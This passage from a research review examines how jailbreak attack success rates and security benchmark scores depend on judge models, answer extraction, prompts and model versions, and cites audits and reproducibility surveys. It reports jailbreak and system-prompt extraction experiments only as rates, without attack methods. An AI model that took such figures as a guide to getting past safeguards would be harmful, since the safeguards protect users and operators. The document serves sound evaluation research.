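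Chouldechova and colleagues used a temperature of 2.0 when they repeated plain requests to the same model. Nguyen and colleagues used 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, so repetition can work without unusual settings. An informal reading of the responses, without written criteria, gave an estimated true success rate of about 42%, fairly close to the rubric's 50%. It is unclear whether the rubric judge scored all 100 responses or only one that the scoring model had picked. If it scored only one, it may have missed successes among the other 99.

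All three models are small, and two of them date from 2023, so none of these percentages describes a current commercial system.

### Six judges against human labels

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels, which can show which judge is closest to what people consider a success. HarmBench's judge is a classifier trained for the purpose. JailbreakBench asks a language model for one overall verdict, and JailbreakRadar, which comes from the comparison of 17 jailbreaks in the previous section, asks it to check three criteria. StrongREJECT uses the rubric. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. JailMeter extracts the relevant passages and judges only those.

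All the judging methods except HarmBench need a general language model, and Mu gave them the same one, a version of Qwen3.8 27B without the usual safety restrictions. An ordinary model might refuse to grade harmful text, adding errors unrelated to the judging method.

The labels came from two existing datasets. JailbreakQR, from *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025), has 400 responses from four models. Three people labeled each response as failed, partially successful or successful, and Mu counted partial successes as successes. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the second dataset, JailMeter-Eva, for *JailMeter* from 330 responses by GPT-4o mini. They left out explicit refusals because most judges recognize those easily, and they counted a response as a success only if it was complete.

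On JailbreakQR, JADES matched human judgments on 92.3% of responses, StrongREJECT on 89.5% and HarmBench on 88.3%. JailbreakBench had the lowest F1 score, at 81.2%, compared with 92.5% for JADES. F1 combines precision (the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct) and recall (the true positive rate).

JADES and StrongREJECT also came first and second on JailMeter-Eva. People labeled 73 of the dataset's responses as successes and 257 as failures, a success rate of 22.1%.

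| Judge | Agreement with people | Successes missed | Failures counted as successes | Resulting ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 6 | 10 | 23.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 93.0% | 8 | 15 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 18 | 30 | 25.8% |

Agreement alone overstates the judges' accuracy here, because a judge that called every response a failure would agree with people 78% of the time. The attack success rates differ less than the error counts because the successes a judge misses partly offset the failures it counts as successes. JailbreakBench made three times as many errors as JADES, but its attack success rate is only 2.5 points higher. This offset depends on the mix of responses and could be lost with a different attack.

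Mu also set out to measure whether the judges behave consistently across types of attack, but the published figures combine all the attacks in each dataset. The closest evidence is that the ranking of the judges stayed broadly the same on two datasets with different attacks and models. Each dataset came from a team that also proposed its own judge, so a team's dataset and judge may share assumptions about what counts as success. JADES also did well on the other team's dataset, which makes its lead more credible.

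Comparing these results with the original papers shows how much they depend on the judge model. Chu and colleagues reported 98.5% agreement for JADES on JailbreakQR, six points more than in Mu's test. StrongREJECT scored much higher in Mu's test, where it detected 65 of 73 successes (89%). Huang and colleagues, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge model, found that it detected only 26% of the successes in JailMeter-Eva. These two tests also differed in temperature, and possibly in threshold.

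The figures from Huang and colleagues imply that, with GPT-4o-mini, StrongREJECT would have given an ASR of about 8% on JailMeter-Eva and JailbreakRadar would have given about 92%, compared with 22% from the human labels. A paper that reports only that it used "an LLM judge" could have obtained any of these numbers from the same responses.

A side experiment by Nguyen and colleagues hints at why the judge model matters. They had models rate the general quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10. Adding an invented book reference raised the average rating from Llama 2 by 0.09 points and lowered the average rating from Qwen3 by 1.47.

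### Whether a shared judge would be enough

If every paper used the same judge, with the same model, instructions and threshold, much of this variation would disappear. Older results could also change considerably. When Chu and colleagues rescored a well-known attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo with JADES, its success rate fell from 93% to 69%. But a shared judge makes a comparison fair only if it errs equally often on everything being compared.

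*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) checked the automated judge behind a ranking by the research organization FAR.AI against human labels for 600 responses. The judge agreed with people on 89.0% of them. It counted 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. It missed almost the same share for the two models that attacks often broke, 24.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% for Grok 4.3. The 89.0% figure is somewhat high because the team rechecked only the labels on which the judge and people had disagreed, which could raise agreement but not lower it.

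The errors varied more by subject. The judge missed 33% of successful attacks in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity. If half of all attacks truly worked in both subjects, it would count about 34% of attacks as successful in biology and 44% in cybersecurity, plus a few false positives. A reader might wrongly conclude that the model resists biology attacks better.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much larger errors. The HarmBench judge was correct on about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. These figures don't necessarily contradict Mu's, because the human labelers saw only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already counted as successes. That selection removes most of the easy refusals and leaves the responses a judge is most likely to misclassify. A small check in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) falls in between. The HarmBench judge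 agreed with people on 82% of responses in one test setting and 90% in another.

Using several judges doesn't solve the problem either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found harmful requests on which four judges were almost unanimous but disagreed with people. Judges trained on similar examples may well make the same mistakes.

Researchers can instead measure the shared judge's errors and correct for them. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, recommends reporting the judge's precision and recall on a human-labeled sample and correcting the ASR for precision. Such a correction can change how attacks rank. In one comparison from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported ASR had the lowest after correction.

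Correcting for precision alone can overshoot, because it removes false successes without restoring the real successes the judge missed. JailbreakBench counted 85 successes on JailMeter-Eva with a precision of 65%. Multiplying these gives 55 successes, or 17%, which is further from the true 22% than the uncorrected 26%. Dividing by the recall of 75% as well raises the estimate to 73, or about 22%. Precision also depends on how often attacks truly succeed, so each attack and model needs a new precision estimate even if the judge's error rates stay constant.

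## An audit of eight cybersecurity knowledge benchmarks

In an audit that Berriche and colleagues published in September 2026, a single pipeline choice moved a score on a security knowledge test by more than 80 percentage points, as the first section described. This happened even though such tests should be easier to score than jailbreaks, because most questions have one correct answer and nobody has to decide whether a response is harmful. *MEQA* (Raldua Veuthey, Majid and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used people and language models to rate the quality of cybersecurity question sets, whereas Berriche and colleagues ran the tests themselves.

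The audit covers eight benchmarks with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions, of which 30,000 come from RedSage-Bench. The smallest benchmark, MMLU-CS, is the 100-question computer security part of a general knowledge test. Most questions are multiple-choice, but CTI-Bench and AthenaBench also include tasks in which models rate how severe a software flaw is or name the group behind an attack. The public versions of some benchmarks are much smaller than the versions described in their papers. SecBench's developers reported 47,910 questions but released 3,000, and only 661 of those are multiple-choice questions in English.

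The tests covered ten models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran on their hosts' computers. The other eight have downloadable weights, and four of those had extra training in cybersecurity.

### Two reconstructions of each pipeline

Berriche and colleagues reconstructed each benchmark's pipeline twice, first from its paper and documentation and then from the code and data its developers released. They compared the two versions on nine settings: prompt template, chat formatting, decoding (how the model chooses its words), maximum response length, stop sequence, extraction rule, scoring rule, denominator and aggregation.

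The audit covered nine settings for each of eight benchmarks, 72 in total. The documentation matched the release on 28 settings, differed from it on eight, and left 36 undefined. A reader with only the documentation therefore could not reproduce 44 of the settings, or 61%. None of the documentation specified a stop sequence. AthenaBench's severity score depends on a constant, 7.7, that appears in a configuration file but not in the paper.

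Where possible, they then changed one setting at a time and measured the effect. For settings that apply after the model has answered, such as the extraction rule, they re-scored stored outputs, which isolates the effect of the new rule. For earlier settings, such as the prompt, they had to generate new outputs, so the measured difference includes both the setting's full effect on the text and any variation between runs. They did not repeat the runs to estimate that variation.

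When they could not isolate an effect either way, they compared the affected model with the median of the unaffected ones. This is weaker evidence because the gap also includes any real difference in ability.

The audit identified 15 recurring faults, called failure modes, and checked all eight benchmarks for each one. Of these 120 checks, 34 found a fault. Every benchmark had at least two faults, and CTI-Bench had eight.

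### Wrong answer keys and misread prompts

Some faults are in the questions. Four language models classified a sample of questions and judged that more than 95% of those in RedSage-Bench, CyberMetric, MMLU-CS and SecBench test recall of facts, while more than 95% of those in AthenaBench require analysis. An overall score on any of these five is weak evidence of the ability that the benchmark rarely tests.

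The answer keys also contain mistakes. One RedSage-Bench question asks for the total length of a network packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The key gives 60 bytes, but the correct answer is 52. To find such errors, Berriche and colleagues flagged a question when at least half of the models with a readable answer agreed on an answer that differed from the key. This produced 1,140 flags. A version of GPT-5.4 with web search checked 998 of them against authoritative sources, such as public vulnerability databases. It judged that the key was wrong and the models right in 238 cases, and that the key was right in 653. In the other 107, it was uncertain or found both wrong. Human reviewers checked 50 of these verdicts and confirmed 46.

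The 238 errors are 23.8% of the checked flags, but the error rate across all questions can't be inferred from this figure because the flagging rule selects suspicious questions. Dividing 238 by all 48,662 questions gives about 0.5%, but this leaves out errors the rule misses. It misses any wrong key that most models agree with, and any question on which the models' answers are too scattered. The flags were also spread very unevenly, with 795 in AthenaBench and none in CyberMetric. Estimating a benchmark-wide error rate would require checking a random sample of questions.

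The largest prompt effect occurs in CyberMetric, whose prompt specifies the answer format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Four models handled this instruction incorrectly. Gemma-4 usually repeated the placeholder. Foundation-Sec, one of the security models, returned nothing on 490 of 500 questions and scored 1.0%, 90.9 points below the median of the unaffected models.

Foundation-Sec scored 85.2% after the auditors reworded the prompt and standardized the other settings. *RedSage* (2026), the paper that introduced RedSage-Bench, reports 83.0% for the same model on the same questions with a different harness. Another security model, Primus-Merged, scored 17.2% with CyberMetric's released code, 86.0% in the standardized run and 83.8% in the RedSage paper. The two separate harnesses produced similar scores, which is good evidence that the low scores reflect the released prompt and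 not the models' knowledge.

A similar result for the SECURE benchmark is less certain because SECURE's developers released no extraction code and Berriche and colleagues wrote their own. Their code took the first letter in each response. Primus-Merged often repeated the list of options before answering, so that letter was usually A, and the model scored 48 points below its peers. Different extraction code might have avoided the problem.

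### Answers cut short

RedSage-Bench's code uses a line break as the stop sequence, so it ends a model's response at the first line break. This works for models that reply with a single letter, but Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so the code cut it off before it had given an answer, and it scored 0.0%. When the auditors let it finish and removed the reasoning before scoring, it scored 85.9%.

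The benchmark's developers may never have seen this fault, because they ran models with optional reasoning in non-reasoning mode. The setting was harmless for those models but made the test useless for another. The audit's appendix is inconsistent about what changed between the two runs. According to one passage, only the stop sequence differed. According to another, the effect also reflects an increase in the response limit from 100 to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words).

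SecEval limits responses to five tokens, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The evaluation code saved the error messages as answers and searched them for the letters A to D. Some of the letters happened to match the answer key, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

A response limit that is slightly too short can produce a believable but wrong score, which is harder to spot than a score close to zero. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on 1,319 mathematics problems and changed only the response limit. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. Someone who saw only the 256-token score might conclude that the model was mediocre at mathematics, but the limit had cut off 59% of its responses. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*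 (2026), a deliberately tight limit of 1,500 tokens made the output of eight of 11 models invalid. All eight produced valid output with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

Decoding settings can also change a model's score. CyberMetric's paper describes sampling words with some randomness, but the released code leaves the decoding settings at their defaults, which in effect made the models always choose the most likely word. Switching to the documented settings raised Primus-Merged's score from 17.2% to 57.2% because the model followed the answer format more often. Eight of the other nine models' scores changed by three points or less.

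Serving software is another possible source of differences, and the audit used the same software for all the downloadable models. Verma cites a study by Pape and colleagues in which changing only the serving software shifted the jailbreak success rate by 8.9 points.

### Reading and counting the answers

Benchmark code has to extract the model's answer from its response. RedSage-Bench's code reports three scores for the same outputs without specifying which is official. Exact matching accepts only the correct letter by itself, while prefix matching accepts any response that begins with it. Primus-Merged tends to give the correct letter and then keep writing, so it scored 0.3% with exact matching and 80.0% with prefix matching.

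A looser extraction rule can be less accurate. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same stored mathematics answers and got scores of 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%. The lowest score came from a loose rule that sometimes extracted intermediate arithmetic instead of the final answer.

The score also depends on how responses are counted when the code cannot extract an answer from them. Suppose two models each answer ten questions. The code extracts four answers from model A's responses, three of them correct, and ten from model B's, seven of them correct.

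| | Correct | Readable | Asked | Correct ÷ readable | Correct ÷ asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 4 | 10 | 75% | 30% |
| Model B | 7 | 10 | 10 | 70% | 70% |

Model A wins under the first rule and loses badly under the second, although the outputs are the same. The first rule rewards a model for failing to give a readable answer to questions it would have got wrong.

In a task where models match a software flaw to its underlying type of weakness, CTI-Bench's released code leaves unreadable answers out of the score. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct, so it scored 100.0%. If unreadable answers were counted as wrong, it would have scored 0.2%. Neither figure is a good estimate of its ability, since it scored 70.9% in the standardized run, but someone who saw a score of 0.2% would at least be likely to check the outputs.

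Multiple-choice tests can avoid extracting answers from a model's text by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters, but the two methods can produce different scores. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by probabilities and 45.7% by written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by probabilities and 85.9% by written answers. Verma found gaps of 56, 12.6 and 1.6 points between the methods on three other models and warns against using the gap as a fixed correction.

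Scoring rules can also differ in how much credit they give. When a model names the wrong group behind an attack, CTI-Bench's lenient score still gives credit if that group is related to the right one. This raised scores by up to 30 points over strict scoring of the same answers. Berriche and colleagues also report a 70-point gap between CTI-Bench's lenient score and AthenaBench's strict one. But the two benchmarks use different questions, so the gap can't be attributed to the scoring rule alone.

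### Largest and median effects

The most extreme figures are for the worst-affected model. The table compares them with the median for seven of the choices. The medians for decoding and partial credit are calculated from individual models' scores in the audit's appendix.

| Choice | Largest effect (points) | Median effect (points) | Models in the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer placeholder in the prompt (CyberMetric) | 90.9 | 81.3 | 4 affected |
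| Leaving out unreadable answers (AthenaBench severity task) | 85.4 | 55.9 | 9 affected |
| Exact or prefix matching (RedSage-Bench) | 79.7 | 1.3 | 10 |
| Written answers or probabilities (RedSage-Bench) | 40.9 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Prompting style (AthenaBench attack techniques) | 40 | 7 | 10 |
| Default or documented decoding (CyberMetric) | 40 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Partial credit for related groups (CTI-Bench) | 30 | 14 | 10 |

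Four of the seven medians are seven points or less. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* found a similar effect from prompt design, with shifts of five to nine points on the four non-security benchmarks it reproduced. The audit gives no median for the stop sequence or the five-token limit because each affected only one model.

A choice with a small median effect can still change some models' scores substantially. Switching between exact and prefix matching changed six models' scores by less than two points and the other four by 24 to 80. Including the third RedSage-Bench rule raises the median spread from 1.3 to about 13 points, because GPT-OSS scores 25.5% under that rule and 0.1% under the other two. A buyer can't know in advance whether a particular model's score will depend heavily on the rule used.

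Even a shift of two or three points matters when models' scores are close. In the standardized run on SecBench, Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.7%, Qwen3.6 89.1% and GPT-5.4 87.7%, and their confidence intervals overlapped heavily.

### What happens to the rankings

Berriche and colleagues built a harness that standardizes the nine settings wherever the meaning of the task allows, and reran all ten models with it. Nine of them moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Of the 80 rankings (ten models on eight benchmarks), 35 changed by three or more places and 21 stayed the same. Gemma-4 rose three to seven places on every benchmark.

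GPT-5.4 was the exception only because of how the auditors handled its failed SecEval run. The published rank changes are consistent with its repaired score of 81.4%. Using the 0.3% score from the released code instead would have moved GPT-5.4 from last place to first, and all ten models by at least three ranks.

Choosing the top model would have been safer than choosing among the others. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 each kept the same rank on six of the eight benchmarks. The four security models changed rank more, and all of them fell three to seven places on MMLU-CS. The pipeline might have misled a company that chose one of them for its high rank on that test.

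Berriche and colleagues randomly resampled the questions 5,000 times to check whether the choice of questions explained these shifts in rank. Every shift of three or more ranks kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the resamples. They resampled only the standardized results and kept the original ranking fixed, so the check doesn't account for chance variation in the original scores. This matters most for MMLU-CS, which has only 100 questions.

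They also compared tasks that test similar skills, using Kendall's tau. This measures how well two rankings agree by looking at every possible pair of models. Penn State's *Kendall Tau-b Correlation Coefficient* calls a pair concordant if both rankings put it in the same order and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With C concordant and D discordant pairs and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

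Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If three models rank A, B, C on one test and B, A, C on another, two pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. The audit uses tau-b, a version that adjusts for ties.

CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both test models on rating the severity of software flaws, but tau between their rankings of ten models was only 0.29. If there were no ties, the rankings put 29 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order and 16 in opposite orders. On the task of naming the group behind an attack, tau was 0.24. Two unrelated rankings of ten models would reach 0.29 by chance about one time in seven, so neither value is strong evidence of agreement.

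Berriche and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to incompatible scoring. For severity, CTI-Bench reports the average error, where lower is better, and AthenaBench converts the error to a percentage, where higher is better. This conversion doesn't change the ranking, apart from ties at zero, as long as each column is sorted from best to worst. Different questions or extraction rules must therefore explain at least part of the disagreement. The size of the disagreement is also uncertain. The original severity scores in the appendix give a tau of about 0.58, so the published 0.29 presumably comes from a different set of scores, perhaps the judge's right-or-wrong verdicts.

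The same models tend to score high or low on most of the 23 tasks, and a single dimension accounts for about 95% of the variation in scores. Adding more tasks of this kind would therefore reveal little about a model's particular strengths in security.

### A harness with choices of its own

Berriche and colleagues say that their harness is a diagnostic tool and that others could defend different choices. They identify four choices that matter: the harness uses a language model to extract answers, counts unreadable answers as wrong, gives no credit for naming a related group, and uses written answers instead of probabilities. The standardized scores therefore depend on these choices and are not the true scores with the errors removed. Some are lower than the originals. Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.0% to 71.8% on SecEval, and the security model Primus-Nemotron fell from 87% to 76% on MMLU-CS.

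How to extract answers also depends on how a company will use the model. None of the eight benchmarks is meant to test whether models follow a format, so it makes sense for the judge to accept a correct answer in the wrong format. But if a company's software has to read the answers automatically, a model that ignores the format is a problem, so a strict extraction rule may better predict how useful the model will be.

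The judge is GPT-5.4, which is also one of the models under test. Berriche and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 regrade the other nine models on all but one task, and the two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.22 points higher under its own judgment. Human reviewers found that the GPT-5.4 judge was right on 113 of 120 deliberately difficult cases. Most of the ranking changes also can't be due to the judge, because the rankings still changed considerably on most benchmarks when the auditors applied one fixed extraction rule to both the old and the new outputs.

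Audits can contain the same kinds of faults as the benchmarks they examine. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes five kinds of failure in a single audit pipeline, none of them visible in the reported numbers. It is a case study of two models and doesn't show how common such failures are.

Berriche and colleagues recommend that developers publish a "pipeline card" for every task, rather than one per benchmark, because tasks within the same benchmark often use different rules. Each card would be readable by both people and software, and would contain the exact prompt, the inference settings, working code for extraction and scoring, and the rule for handling unreadable answers. Each run should also have a record of the model version, the date and the raw outputs, so that others can re-score it.

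Berriche and colleagues also want developers to report how many responses were unreadable and how stable the rankings are, and to recheck answer keys as security databases change. Software can detect an empty response or a missing setting, but people have to decide what the test should reward, such as whether naming a related group deserves credit. They recommend writing those decisions into the code, where others can see and change them.

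## Surveys of published papers and code

Berriche and colleagues audited eight benchmarks, too few to show how often documentation and code don't match. Other researchers have therefore reviewed dozens of published papers and tried to run the accompanying code.

### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), Evertz, Risse and colleagues reviewed the 72 papers on language models and security that appeared at eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 38 study the security or safety of the models themselves, and 34 use models for security work such as finding vulnerabilities. The sample covers research papers in general, not just benchmark papers.

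The team looked for nine pitfalls, flaws in method or reporting that can make results misleading or hard to reproduce. Two reviewers labeled each paper independently and then discussed their disagreements. They marked a pitfall as fully present, partly present or, if the evidence was strong but indirect, likely present. Every paper had at least one pitfall fully or partly present. The papers discussed only 15.7% of their pitfalls, or about 41 of 261.

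The table covers the five most common pitfalls. Agreement is Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

| Pitfall | Papers affected | Papers that discuss it | Reviewer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | 62 (86%) | 0 | 0.69 |
| Data leakage | 47 (65%) | 10 | 0.28 |
| Surrogate fallacy | 34 (47%) | 5 | 0.27 |
| Context truncation | 24 (33%) | 10 | 0.39 |
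| Prompt sensitivity | 23 (32%) | 5 | 0.77 |

Model ambiguity means that a paper doesn't identify its models precisely enough for others to use the same ones. A paper that gives the exact version of a downloadable model but omits its numerical precision still counts as fully having this pitfall. None of the 62 papers discussed the problem, which is unsurprising because authors who notice a missing version number can usually just add it.

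Of the five pitfalls, only model ambiguity directly prevents others from rerunning a test. A study that uses one fixed prompt for every model without justifying it has the prompt sensitivity pitfall, even if it publishes the prompt in full so that anyone can reproduce the score.

Researchers commit the surrogate fallacy when they test some models and draw conclusions about others, for example by trying an attack on a small open model and writing that it works on large commercial ones. Reviewers marked the pitfall as only partly present in 19 of the 34 affected papers, a label they also used for vague claims about language models in general. The low agreement between reviewers suggests that they often disagreed about how broadly a claim applied.

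Data leakage is mostly what earlier sections called contamination. For 27 of the 47 papers the label is only "likely", typically because the test data was online before the model's training ended. Evertz and colleagues checked this assumption for PrimeVul, a public collection of real software flaws. They gave seven models the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 programmers' notes on code changes, and none of the models completed any correctly. This suggests that the 65% may be too high, though it doesn't rule out contamination, because a model can learn from text that it can't recite. Leakage does affect scores when it occurs, since adding 20% of the test items to a small model's training data raised its F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11.

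Context truncation occurs when software cuts off the part of an input that exceeds the model's length limit. Eight of the 15 papers on finding vulnerabilities used at least one model limited to 512 tokens. About half of the vulnerable functions in three common datasets are longer than that, so the flaw a model was supposed to find may have been cut off. Current models accept much longer inputs, so this problem has probably become rarer.

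Evertz and colleagues did not publish which papers had which pitfalls, because they wanted to avoid damaging reputations. Outsiders therefore can't check individual labels, which matters most for the three pitfalls with low agreement.

### What an unnamed version can hide

Evertz and colleagues ran the same attacks on different versions of the same models to test whether model ambiguity affects results. They put a secret key in the system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential, and made about 1,000 attempts to extract it across 16 types of attack.

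The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% of the time on the January 2024 snapshot. That difference is far too large to be chance, and a paper that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have reported either figure. The evidence that snapshots differ is weaker for the other models. Chance could easily explain the differences between two snapshots of GPT-4 (9.6% and 8.1%) and among three of GPT-4 Turbo (1.8% to 2.3%). GPT-4o's rate fell from 1.0% to 0.1% between its first two snapshots, but this was a change from about ten successes to one.

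The team varied the numerical precision of the downloadable models, from 2 bits per weight up to the uncompressed original. It took the models from Ollama and, for two of them, also from TheBloke, a publisher of compressed models. The table gives attack success rates at four of the seven precision levels.

| Model | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Ollama) | 32.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 21.2% |
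| CodeLlama 7B (Ollama) | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B (TheBloke) | 67.3% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B (Ollama) | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B (TheBloke) | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |

Evertz and colleagues conclude that heavily compressed models appear more vulnerable. At 2 bits, this is true of Llama 3.1 and CodeLlama, but the Ollama version of Llama 2 had its lowest attack success rate, possibly because such heavy compression left it too impaired to repeat the key. The 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 also resisted the attacks better than the uncompressed model, so readers can't correct for an unreported precision by assuming that less compression is safer.

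The source of the files mattered even more for CodeLlama at 8 bits, where the attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time with Ollama's version and 63.3% with TheBloke's. The experiment doesn't show whether the compression method, the formatting of the prompt or the software caused the gap. The number of attempts is also uncertain. All seven published rates for TheBloke's CodeLlama are exact multiples of 1/98, which suggests about 100 attempts per precision level instead of 1,000. Even with 98 attempts, a gap of 49 points can't plausibly be chance.

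Evertz and colleagues also tested a hate speech detection method whose original paper named its model only as "GPT-4". The method detected between 41% and 82% of hateful posts, depending on which of three models it used. They describe all three as GPT-4 snapshots, but one is GPT-4.1, and their table of attack results lists another under GPT-4 Turbo. The range therefore shows how much results can vary among models loosely called "GPT-4", but it overstates how much one model changes between snapshots.

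### Trying to run 31 safety benchmarks

Even a paper that identifies its models exactly is hard to check if its code doesn't run. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested the code of 31 safety benchmarks released between November 2022 and November 2024. Twelve concern jailbreaks, six prompt injection and 13 hallucination. Hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods, is not a security problem in the sense used here.

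Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, worked separately on the same type of server. Each followed a benchmark's installation guide, tried to run its example scripts and fixed whatever broke. If the code still didn't run after four hours of setup and debugging, they recorded it as not runnable. The work took more than 220 hours. When the two got different results, the study used the more favorable one.

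The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Outcome | Jailbreak and prompt injection | Hallucination | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Ran after changes | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Did not run within four hours | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| No code to run | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 18 | 13 | 31 |

Twelve of the 31 benchmarks (39%) ran without changes, and the share is the same without the hallucination benchmarks. Chu and colleagues also write that 61% of benchmark repositories need changes before they run, but that figure includes the seven benchmarks with no code. Of the 24 with code, half ran without changes and only three never ran.

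Four hours is a generous limit, since 32 of the 42 researchers surveyed by the same team said they would spend less than two hours finding out whether a repository was usable. Getting an example to run took about two hours on average, including the script's running time. Only five benchmarks (16%) had flawless installation guides. Judging by their agreement scores, the testers reached different verdicts on two of the 24 repositories, so whether code is counted as running depends partly on who tests it.

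Of the 31 benchmark papers, 87% had a public repository, compared with 44% of 382 other papers on the same three topics.

Chu and colleagues also examined which benchmarks other researchers adopt, using citations per day as a measure, although a citation doesn't prove that anyone ran the benchmark. Citations rose with the prominence of a benchmark's best-known author (a rank correlation of 0.71). Benchmarks with runnable code had more citations than those with no accessible code, but the study found no significant difference between code that ran immediately and code that needed repairs. Citations also didn't rise with code quality as measured by programs that check style, errors and complexity. Those programs can't check whether a benchmark scores answers correctly, so the finding doesn't show that researchers ignore that kind of quality.

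### How unchanged code stops working

Code can stop working even if nobody edits it, because the software and services it depends on change, a problem often called software decay. Most research code uses libraries, which are packages of code that other people maintain. If a benchmark's installation file doesn't specify, or "pin", a library's version, the computer usually installs the newest one, which may no longer accept the old commands.

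Of the 27 benchmark repositories, 21 used OpenAI's Python library. Version 1.0 of the library replaced the commands for sending requests to a model. Four repositories still used the old commands without pinning a version, and two mixed old and new commands, so no single version of the library would work with either.

The two testers fixed these failures differently. One rewrote the requests to follow OpenAI's migration guide. The other left the benchmark's commands unchanged and either added code to translate them or altered the library itself. Both fixes worked, but each produced a slightly different pipeline under the same benchmark name, so two papers could report scores on that benchmark without mentioning that they had run different code.

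Chu and colleagues did not measure whether the repairs changed any scores. A repair could change scores if, for example, one version of the code retries a failed request and the other scores the error message as an answer, as SecEval's code did.

Pinning library versions keeps later updates from breaking code, but it can't preserve a model that runs only on its provider's computers. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 18 studies from 2024 that used OpenAI models and had released code. Five of the studies relied on models that had since been retired, and six had library version problems.

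Containers, which package a program with the software it needs, are also only a partial solution. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) tested a benchmark that supplied instructions for building containers. Some builds failed because the instructions downloaded parts of an old operating system from servers that no longer offered them. Changing one to three lines to use an archive instead fixed three of the cases. A saved copy of the finished container would have avoided the problem.

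However, some reruns fail for reasons other than decay. Chen also tried to run the code of 18 papers on using AI to reproduce, exploit or repair software vulnerabilities. Ten worked unmodified and one more worked after a small repair. Five had no list of required libraries in the expected place, probably since their release. Running old code only once generally doesn't show how much of it worked when it was published.

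### Code that runs and results that hold

Neither of the two main surveys checked whether the code reproduced the papers' results. Chu and colleagues ran example scripts, but a script can finish without errors and still produce a different score from the published one.

Olszewski and colleagues spent over eight person-years on 744 papers about AI from leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022, according to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026). Only 298 of the papers came with code or data. The team could run 46% of these, but only 20% of the repositories they tested gave the published results.

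Angermeir and colleagues tried to reproduce results from studies that use language models, starting with 85 software engineering papers, of which 69 used OpenAI models. Only five had complete enough code to rerun, and the team could not fully reproduce any of them. One paper reported that models translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly into other languages, but in 15 new runs the rate never rose above 56%. The paper had named its model only as GPT-4, so the team had to choose a snapshot, and nobody can tell whether the original figure was wrong or came from a different version.

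Even a successful rerun may only weakly confirm a published result. Angermeir and colleagues counted a result as reproducible if it fell within the range that covered 95% of their new results. In a study on finding vulnerabilities, a published precision of 75.2% passed this test, but precision in the 30 new runs varied from 50% to 82%, so quite different published figures would have passed too.

Chen looked at a different problem, where the code runs but falsely reports success. The benchmark contains 102 cases, each meant to demonstrate a known software vulnerability. Chen took cases that had reported success and reran them on a version of the software in which the developers had fixed the flaw. A genuine demonstration should fail there, but in 20 of 30 cases the sign of success still appeared. One script, for example, crashed the program in a way that works on any version, so the crash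 wasn't evidence of the vulnerability.

The 20 cases probably include some false alarms. The package servers had no fix to install for some of the older systems, so the supposedly fixed version may still have been vulnerable. The study has a single author, who describes the results as exploratory, and it covers only one benchmark in this much detail. It shows that success messages can be wrong, but the two-thirds rate may not hold for other benchmarks.

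### Whether practice has improved

The samples in *Chasing Shadows* and *Benchmark of Benchmarks* end in 2024, before most current models existed. Chu and colleagues found no significant improvement in runnability over time, but they compared half-year groups of 2, 9, 16 and 3 benchmarks, which are so small that the comparison could easily have missed a real improvement.

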